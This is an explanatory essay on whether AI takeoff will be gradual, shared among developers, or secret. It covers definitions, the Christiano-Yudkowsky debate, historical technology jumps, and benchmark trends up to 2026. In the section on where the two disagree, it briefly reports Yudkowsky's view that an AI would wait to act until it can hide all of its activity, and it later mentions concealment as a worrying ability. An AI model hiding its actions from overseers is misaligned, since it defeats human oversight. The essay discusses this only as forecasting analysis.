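# Why AI progress may be gradual even if human-level AI is transformative: diffusion, close competitors and secret projects

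## What "gradual" means and how the argument runs

In AI forecasting, a gradualist expects machines to pass human ability in small steps, with several developers close together throughout. The rival view is that one project will cross some threshold and leave everyone else behind, possibly within days. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these views in 2008. Ten years later, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's gradualist side and added arguments of his own. The labels are relative, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

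Many gradualists expect AI to change the world as much as industrialization did. They disagree with their opponents only about how that change will happen.

### Human-level AI, transformative AI and takeoff

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Other definitions are slightly stricter or looser. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys it discusses use a stricter standard, machines that outperform people at every task. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In one 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

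Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the term in 2016 to describe what it wanted to fund. Holden Karnofsky's definition, in Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately allows for systems that lack many human abilities. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four published definitions and finds them all somewhat ambiguous.

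Here, "human-level" describes what a system can do, and "transformative" describes its effect on the world. An AI that was superb at chemistry and engineering but hopeless at everything else might be transformative without being human-level. A human-level AI that cost a million dollars an hour to run might not transform anything for years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says takeoff starts when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The machine later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and takeoff ends when it far exceeds that level. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use nearly the same definition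 but allow a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. These definitions don't depend on when human-level AI arrives, so, as Bostrom pointed out, someone could think it is very far off and still expect a fast takeoff.

### Three questions inside one word

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a "breakthrough within a small group" with "a continuous acceleration" across the wider economy or a large firm. These were usually called fast takeoff and slow takeoff. But the contrast combines three questions, and someone who calls progress gradual may be answering any one of them.

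- Is progress continuous? It is if it contains no discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure people were already trying to improve.
- Is it slow? This is a question about calendar time and nothing else.
- Do many developers share it? They do if the leader has near peers, developers close enough behind to reach its present level within months. The leader is whoever holds the frontier, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not.

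The answers to any two of these questions can differ. For example, progress can be continuous and still take little calendar time. Suppose a company reaches human-level AI in January and makes its model a little better every week. By September the model is far beyond any person, even though there was no jump in any week. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a forecast of roughly this shape from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson modelled a world in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

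How long a takeoff takes is also separate from how many developers take part. Suppose twelve laboratories hire away each other's staff and copy each other's methods within weeks, and AI systems do most of the research at all twelve. If they all went from human-level AI to far beyond it in the same year, the takeoff would be fast even though many developers shared in it. A takeoff could also be slow with a single developer, for example if a state monopoly owned the world's only suitable chip factories and took thirty years to make the same progress without competitors.

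That leaves continuity and the number of developers, which can vary independently. A company could stop publishing and release nothing for a year while its model improves in even steps from human-level to far beyond, and its rivals stand still because they cannot get enough chips. Progress would then be continuous and fast, but confined to one project. Alternatively, somebody could post a training method online that is worth ten years of progress at the old rate, and thirty laboratories could be running it by the end of the month. That would be a sharp jump made by many developers at once.

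### How slow is slow?

Bostrom divided takeoffs by duration:

| Takeoff | Time from human-level to far beyond | What people could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond carrying out plans already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, negotiate treaties, try one approach after another |

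Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he didn't rule out a slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the terms differently, counting anything from days to months as fast and anything from years to decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by theirs. The term "slow takeoff" is therefore not very informative without a timescale.

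Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which avoids having to measure intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Growth can be very fast and still count as slow takeoff under this test. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano's slow takeoff includes a period in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, followed by even faster growth. Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the essay, including its heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The idea is that if weaker systems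 are already useful, AI's effects begin earlier.

World output fails this test if it doubles in some number of years without first having doubled within four times that span. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, looked for such cases in historical estimates that go back to well before agriculture began. He found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the start of farming and has sparse records. The Industrial Revolution is not on his list, so it was gradual by this standard.

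Bostrom's categories and Christiano's test also cover different periods. Bostrom measures from the arrival of human-level AI, while the growth that satisfies Christiano's test can come earlier, from less capable systems. Suppose AI somewhat below human level doubles world output over four years, and the first human-level system then becomes vastly more capable than people in five days. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but fast by Bostrom's categories. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could also develop slowly and fail Christiano's test if it remains a small part of the economy until late. Neither measure depends on the number of developers, so a single firm could produce all the growth that Christiano's test requires.

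### The argument, premise by premise

With the three questions apart, the case for a shared transition can go into numbered steps.

1. Before AI reaches any given level of ability, somebody builds AI at a slightly lower level that is nearly as useful.
2. Each new level soon reaches other developers.
3. So the leader's advantage over its near peers stays at months.
4. A lead of months does not let one party overpower the rest.

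Therefore several developers go through the transition to AI far beyond human ability together, and no one of them dominates it.

Premise 1 adds usefulness to the claim of continuity. Christiano's reason for it is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. The premise matters to the argument because it keeps each step small. If one advance could put its owner ten years ahead in an afternoon, rivals would have to reproduce ten years' worth of progress to catch up.

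Premise 2 is about diffusion, the spread of methods and abilities from one developer to another. Adoption, the uptake of existing AI by firms, governments and households, is separate and does not matter to the premise. A training method can reach every major laboratory within a few months while most offices go on working as before.

Step 3 follows from the two before it, but the meaning of "months" depends on how the lead is measured. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Suppose the leader had the follower's current abilities eight months ago, and the follower could reach the leader's present level in three months because it can borrow methods the leader had to invent.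 Then the calendar lag is eight months and the catch-up time is three. Step 3 is most naturally read as a claim about the calendar lag. It doesn't specify the capability gap, since eight months may bring a modest or a huge gain in ability, depending on how fast AI is progressing.

The argument therefore also needs premise 4, that a lead of months does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough that its holder could dominate the world if it chose to. Whether the holder would use the advantage to suppress its competitors is a separate question for him.

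### From "shared" to "slow"

The conclusion so far is about how many developers take part, not how long progress takes. It therefore holds for the twelve laboratories that went from human-level AI to far beyond it in one year. Their AI systems were doing the research. When AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, this forms a research feedback loop. Such a loop can run across a whole field as well as inside one company.

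Bostrom's own account of takeoff speed helps to locate what is missing. He wrote it as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's expression, a system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Bostrom stressed that the expression is only qualitative until somebody says how to measure its terms. Progress speeds up if AI supplies more and more of the design effort and recalcitrance does not rise to match, whether that effort comes from one laboratory or from twenty that copy each other.

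To get from "shared" to "slow", then, a gradualist has to add another premise:

5. Progress by the whole field is not itself explosive.

Step 3 implies that the leader cannot progress faster than its close competitors for long, and premise 5 limits how fast the whole field can progress. Together they rule out an explosive takeoff by anyone. Without premise 5, the whole field could progress at any speed, even with close competition.

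Much of the older literature argues in the opposite direction, from the speed of takeoff to the number of competitors. Bostrom's initial analysis was that in a fast takeoff one project would almost certainly finish before another had started, that a slow takeoff would probably involve several projects at once, and that a moderate one could go either way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise thought that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to catch up. This inference is reasonable, although the thirty-year chip monopoly shows that it can fail. But we can't infer how long a takeoff will last from the fact that many developers share it.

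### Where secrecy enters

A secret project is an AI effort whose abilities or existence its owners hide from rivals and the public. The clearest case would be a covert military programme. A milder and more ordinary case is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model, especially for AI research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

Secrecy threatens premise 2 most directly. Rivals cannot copy a method they have never heard of, and discovering it themselves can take much longer. Step 3 depends on premise 2, so if that premise fails, a lead could grow from months into years without outsiders knowing its size.

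Premise 4 has a different weakness. A lead of months might be harmless partly because the parties who are behind can see it and respond by spending more, forming alliances or calling in regulators. They won't respond if they don't know they are behind.

Premise 1 can still hold when a project is secret, because the intermediate systems exist inside the project. But outsiders see only the final system, so a year of small steps looks like one large jump. Premise 5 is about the pace of the whole field, which secrecy affects only indirectly, for example by making developers repeat work others have already done.

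How much secrecy is possible depends on the speed of the takeoff. Bostrom reasoned that a slow takeoff would leave plenty of time for the news to get out, and that a fast one would be over before news made any difference. He thought a small group of insiders might keep developments secret as they unfolded if the takeoff lasted months or years. At that speed, he thought, there might or might not be several competing projects.

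## Why somewhat weaker systems should come first

Premise 1 is that before AI reaches any given level of ability, somebody builds slightly weaker AI that is nearly as useful. Hardly anyone disputes that the weaker AI comes first, but people disagree about whether the AI that comes just before a world-changing one changes the world almost as much.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that somewhat weaker systems should come first because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself. He claims that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. Incredibly intelligent AI would therefore be a small step up from slightly weaker AI that had already transformed the world.

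Christiano assumes that people want what AI can do and will pay to have it early, not that technology naturally advances smoothly. A passage of his essay that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021 uses investors as an example. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have justified raising $5 billion for an AI that would merely transform the world, because it would have earned six months of absurd profits. An army that expects a decisive advantage from AI has the same reason to buy a smaller advantage sooner.

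He makes a similar argument about universality, by which he means a system's ability to learn to do anything given enough time. If universality is very valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first universal AIs will be poor, and people will then improve them.

Katja Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) appeared on the same day as Christiano's essay, and she remarked that he had had basically the same idea at the same time. It announced AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which collects arguments for a sudden jump and replies to each. Grace found none of the arguments compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

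One of those arguments is that a developer with one human-level AI can run a huge number of copies, so the world's supply of intelligence seems to leap overnight. But any software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, and on each machine it replaces a slightly worse one. Copying makes an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one. The comparison with other software holds only if slightly worse AI already exists and has many copies running, which is premise 1.

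In 2021 Christiano expected coding assistants to be bad, then slightly less bad, and to speed up programming a great deal well before AI became overwhelming. He also expected AI's output to match that of people at some point in each field. From then on, he thought, AI's impact would take something like a year to double, not weeks.

### How often technologies jump

If Christiano is right about how people develop technology, big jumps should be rare in technologies generally. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the historical record.

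The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly broke from the earlier trend and wasn't just noise in patchy data.

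They went looking for trouble. They collected technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, offered a bounty for suggestions, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years. Twelve, or 32%, contained a large and robust one. Ten events were responsible for all of these:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
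| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
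| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. It supposes that a third of those would pass the stricter AI Impacts test, which would leave four in 50.

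These figures favour Christiano, but less than they might have. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to think. On average they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. She also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow.

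Most of the jumps were also in product features. AI Impacts separated these features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the purpose of the whole activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker can process in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship. This is encouraging for Christiano's claim, which is about usefulness, because many of the most extreme jumps were in things that were not very useful.

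Only two of the trends were about AI, which Grace says isn't very many. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, though there were just two earlier years to compare it with.

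### When a small improvement pays off all at once

A technology can improve in small steps and still bring a sudden benefit. Boats get a little better each year, and one year somebody can reach the next island. AI might also improve steadily until it can suddenly do something transformative.

AI Impacts replies with an example about guns. Suppose that a gun firing at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500, that speed otherwise matters only a little, and that the best guns today fire at 100. Gun makers can see how valuable the faster gun would be, so they won't wait for ordinary progress to reach that speed. They will put a lot of effort into building one as long as it costs less than a hundred times as much as an ordinary gun.

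Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $1,000 to its owner and costs $900. The fast gun is worth $100,000, but the first maker to produce one has to charge $89,000 to cover the costs. Gun speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres a second, while the value a buyer gets for each dollar barely improves, from $1.11 to $1.12. It improves more later, as makers learn to produce the fast gun more cheaply.

If people foresee a threshold, they will probably reach it early, while doing so is still expensive. This applies Christiano's argument about investors to the case that seems to fit it least. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well history supports it. Nuclear weapons fit it to some extent, because they were vastly more powerful for their weight than conventional explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive force.

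However, the gun makers have to foresee the threshold, and sometimes nobody does. According to Grace, by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, the weapons seem to have already been well worth developing on a huge scale. That left no time for a long series of expensive, feeble atomic bombs. AI developers may know roughly what they want from AI without knowing which improvement will deliver it.

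A further problem is that customers care about value for money, but an army facing the fast gun doesn't care what the enemy paid for it. Nuclear weapons may have been poor value as explosives, but a country that had them could do things no other country could. So the gun argument is good evidence against sudden profits but much weaker evidence against sudden power, which is what matters for whether one project could dominate the rest.

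AI Impacts argues that AI would overtake people gradually, because people differ widely in skill and the comparison comes out differently for each task. An AI would pass the worst translators before the best ones, and it would pass translators before plumbers. This answers the concern that overtaking people might itself be a threshold, since nobody wants to hire an AI that is slightly worse than a person at the same price.

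### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepts that people will always be able to look back and find earlier systems that seem to lead up to the final one. But he argues that such a precursor can have 95% of the technology without having 95% of the effect, or even 10% of it. He asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Similarly, he says, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and has a tenth of its transactions.

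Christiano answered that he had no strong view about shares of the technology. He claims that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as any world-ending prototype. On his view, if one AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. This claim is better than the one Yudkowsky attacked because it doesn't require anyone to count ideas, but it is also bolder. Yudkowsky denies exactly this claim, and he offers cases in which the earlier system couldn't do practically the same thing.

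#### The nuclear pile

In 1942 physicists built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky says that an hour earlier there was a pile that was almost critical. Each atom that splits in a pile releases neutrons that can split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each one causes. Two piles with almost identical designs can behave in opposite ways. Over ten thousand rounds of splitting, a burst of activity shrinks about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

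Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could be like a nuclear pile reaching its critical point. Christiano replies that AI will help with AI research a little before it helps a lot, so the research feedback loop will already be speeding things up when AI takes over most of the work. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison. In a pile below the critical point, the reaction dies out because too few neutrons cause another split, and AI research has no obvious equivalent. Any AI that can reliably find improvements to itself will go on finding them, whether quickly or slowly.

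The pile is a good counterexample to the general rule that small changes have small effects. It is a less persuasive analogy for AI, because human researchers have been improving AI for decades and progress can begin without a self-sustaining process starting first.

#### The Wright Flyer

None of the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their 1903 aeroplane flew under power, even slowly. Yudkowsky sees this as a clear case of a technology going from not working to working, with no weaker working version in between.

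In cases like this, Christiano generally asks when the first working version appears. If it appears before the technology would be a big deal, the technology becomes a big deal gradually, as people improve it. He expects this to be normal because people start trying early. The Flyer fits his account rather well. Grace gives its top speed as about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, and early planes flew only hundreds of feet. No plane crossed the Atlantic without stopping until 1919.

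But that crossing is one of the ten great jumps in the table. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none of them could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The first one to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. So the first plane was of little use, as Christiano would expect, but once planes had enough range, they overtook ships in a single jump. People could have predicted this by tracking the range of aircraft, but not by tracking only transatlantic speeds.

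#### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky says that it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go ability. A graph of Go-playing strength would not have shown the many small steps in AI methods that led to AlphaGo.

Christiano thinks AlphaGo could leap ahead because so little had been invested in Go programs before it. A single programmer could write one of the best, until DeepMind spent far more on the problem. Even in a field with so little investment, he estimated the leap at a few years' worth of progress. He expected AI as a whole to attract hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, after which nobody could leap ahead of the field as DeepMind had in Go. An individual project might still improve suddenly if somebody told its engineers about a trick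 they had missed, but the leading projects would already know it.

Yudkowsky then asked whether trillions of dollars might go into AI in general while the crucial method came from an unusual part of the field, where one company could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Christiano agreed that his view ruled this out. He expected the decisive technology to be a clear example of what everyone was already funding, and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

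I think Christiano's reply is most useful in the case of AlphaGo, because it explains the jump and also implies that we should expect another where few people are working toward a large prize.

#### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but nowhere near 10% of the impact.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. It selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which has little to do with science, technology or passing on knowledge. So there could easily be simple changes to a chimpanzee brain that would make it far better at science but that evolution wasn't selecting for. When such changes did happen to occur, abilities that hadn't been selected for improved rapidly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a small change would make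 their product ten times as useful, they will look for it and make it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Companies that care about profit don't overlook something this important for long.

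AI Impacts makes the same point about evolution and adds that humans may owe their success less to greater individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover. If so, chimpanzees and humans may differ less in intelligence than their achievements suggest.

Yudkowsky concedes that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, but he thinks the human case is still evidence of what is possible. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also build nuclear power stations. He argues that because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must unlock an enormous range of abilities together, and that AI developers might hit on something similar.

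It is unclear whether people who aimed for that change from the start would have approached it smoothly. In the discussion under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one participant imagines selecting animals directly for their ability to reach civilization. Christiano would expect much steadier progress than our ancestors made, while the participant leans slightly towards expecting much the same sudden rise. According to another reply, simple changes probably did exist, and the question is whether human designers would miss them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critiques Christiano's reply, but even its author moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

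I think Christiano's argument is stronger, but not by enough to dismiss the example. Developers can only select for what they can recognize and measure. If the change that matters looks unpromising until it is complete, wanting useful systems won't lead developers to it early, just as evolution, which didn't select for usefulness, didn't reach it early.

### Where the two of them really disagree

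Some of Yudkowsky's objections are about the world around the AI. He says an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait to act until it can hide everything, so a small improvement in concealment can completely change its behaviour. He also expects regulation to keep useful systems off the market. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He could therefore accept that abilities improve steadily and still expect very little to happen until the end.

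This made it hard for the two to find anything to bet on. By the end of the conversation, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky didn't expect a company to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, but thought one might do so with an AI that could end the world. Yudkowsky agreed. His other reason for expecting this was that the dangerous system would be the first to reach what he called the real core of generality, or the first whose self-improvement passed the critical point, though Christiano thought these models were bonkers.

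The historical examples don't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks general intelligence is made of many parts that developers can improve and sell one by one, while Yudkowsky thinks some of the parts do little until they are combined. Ten years of improving products might not change either one's mind.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one bet, on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the mid-2020s. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat likelier than Christiano did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad. This is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recommended updating only a little if an AI won, and its author couldn't say how the bet connected to the rest of the argument.

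Yudkowsky also objected that showing a weaker AI comes before a stronger one doesn't show how long before, and I don't think Christiano fully answered him. When Christiano wrote that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, Yudkowsky complained that readers would hear "five years before" when the argument is equally consistent with five days. Christiano's reasoning about investors does imply some gap, because people need time to raise money and train a model, but it doesn't show how long that gap would be.

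### What the record shows so far

AI has since attracted the kind of money Christiano imagined, so there is now some evidence from a field with many competitors. Two measures support different conclusions.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, going from roughly 8 points a year to 15. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. So the trend got steeper in 2024 and has been fairly straight since, with no sudden jump in which a single model arrived years ahead of schedule.

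ARC-AGI-3 is very different. It is a set of unfamiliar games, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at launch was 0.5%. According to the Foundation's reports on the two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These scores are directly comparable. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

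One measure can leap while the other climbs steadily partly because of averaging. If one test in forty rises by 60 points and the rest rise by one point each, a simple average rises by about two and a half. Epoch's method is more elaborate than a simple average, but it also combines many tests. At any moment, some of these are too hard for every model and others are so easy that no model can improve its score, so scores change only on the rest.

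The other part of the answer is that a score can stay near zero while the underlying skill improves, and then shoot up. In a game that requires twenty correct decisions in a row, a player who gets each one right 77% of the time will win about one game in two hundred. If the player improves to 98%, they will win about two games in three. The actual games and their scoring are more complicated than this example.

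In the debate that followed the 2021 conversation, the writer Gwern pointed out that language models had improved steadily at predicting text, but no one could have worked out from their prediction scores when they would become useful. Yudkowsky called the argument from smooth trends a shell game. He said that abilities jump about, and then somebody produces an underlying measure that rose smoothly and asks everyone to expect smooth abilities. Christiano replied that he would predict gradual progress on whatever measure Yudkowsky chose, whether it was money, jobs or any test already in use.

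ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that reply, but weaker evidence than it looks. The test was new, and its designers had chosen tasks that AI was bad at. There was no earlier trend, so we can't say how many years of progress the rise in scores represents. Developers had also only just begun to compete on it, so it resembles Go before DeepMind more than AI in general. The effect of OpenAI's memory features also shows how much of a score can depend on something other than the model.

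The index is the better evidence for premise 1, which is about the general level of AI and how useful it is. The index covers many abilities that developers have been competing to improve for years, so it should have jumped if a model had leapt well past all earlier ones in general ability. But it measures performance on tests, and usefulness may not rise at the same rate. The index could also rise steadily despite a jump in one particular ability, which would still be worrying if that ability were concealment or breaking into computers.

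Even on ARC-AGI-3, a weaker system came first. Claude Opus 5, from a different company, came only six weeks before Astra and had about half its score. Christiano was right about the order, but it doesn't guarantee much time, as Yudkowsky argued.

AI is also progressing so quickly that a jump worth only a few years of progress can be large. AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of past progress, which makes sense for bridges and ships. In AI, a jump worth two years at the recent rate would add about 28 points to Epoch's index, more than the roughly 24 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.

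## How abilities spread between developers, and how close they are

Premise 2 is that each new level of ability soon reaches other developers. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, disagreeing over whether the growth of AI would be local, meaning confined to one project, or shared across many. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

### The dispute over locality

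Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools, uses them to design better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved it. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", he wrote, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a project that cuts itself off from everyone else will fall behind.

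Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's team produced better software, but the people using it had the same brains as before. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own designer. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could start this process inside one project, whose AI might then far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours.

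Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted them all. Leads are larger when competitors have very unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they need each other's products. Yudkowsky added, among other things, that competitors share less when they think they are racing for a Holy Grail than when they expect modest, steady rewards.

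The disagreement was about which conditions would matter most. Hanson noted that the ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every rival form, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases, and he expected the next great jump in growth to be worldwide unless new barriers to sharing information appeared. The inference is sensible but rests on a handful of events.

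Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw what modern AI would look like. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common knowledge by hand, and Yudkowsky underestimated the importance of sheer computing power. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was the kind of simple, powerful idea that Yudkowsky expected to matter. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and anyone could use it, which shows that deep insights can drive a field without staying inside one project.

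### How a follower gets what the leader has

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If everyone learns a trick that makes training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute (the computing power used to train and run models) is still tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. The channels below differ in how much more they help followers than leaders.

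#### Publication

A paper shares ideas, but usually not the training data or the finished weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Rivals can read it the same day, but they still have to supply the data and chips and work out which details matter. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving.

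In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built the method into its Kimi K2 model of July 2025. But OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too, and some ideas help large companies more than small ones. The transformer is one example, because its advantage over earlier designs grows with compute.

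#### Staff who change employer

Researchers know things that aren't in any paper, such as which promising experiments failed. When they move to a rival company, it gains that knowledge as soon as they start work, but it still has to provide the chips, the data and a team that can use their advice.

Meta hired heavily in 2025 for its new Superintelligence Labs. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, this almost exactly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The new staff probably helped, but Meta could also afford a vast number of chips, so this case doesn't show what hiring achieves by itself.

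Money also affects which way people move. Epoch AI estimated that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some people do move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Others go the opposite way, so the movement of staff doesn't clearly favour followers.

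#### Shared suppliers

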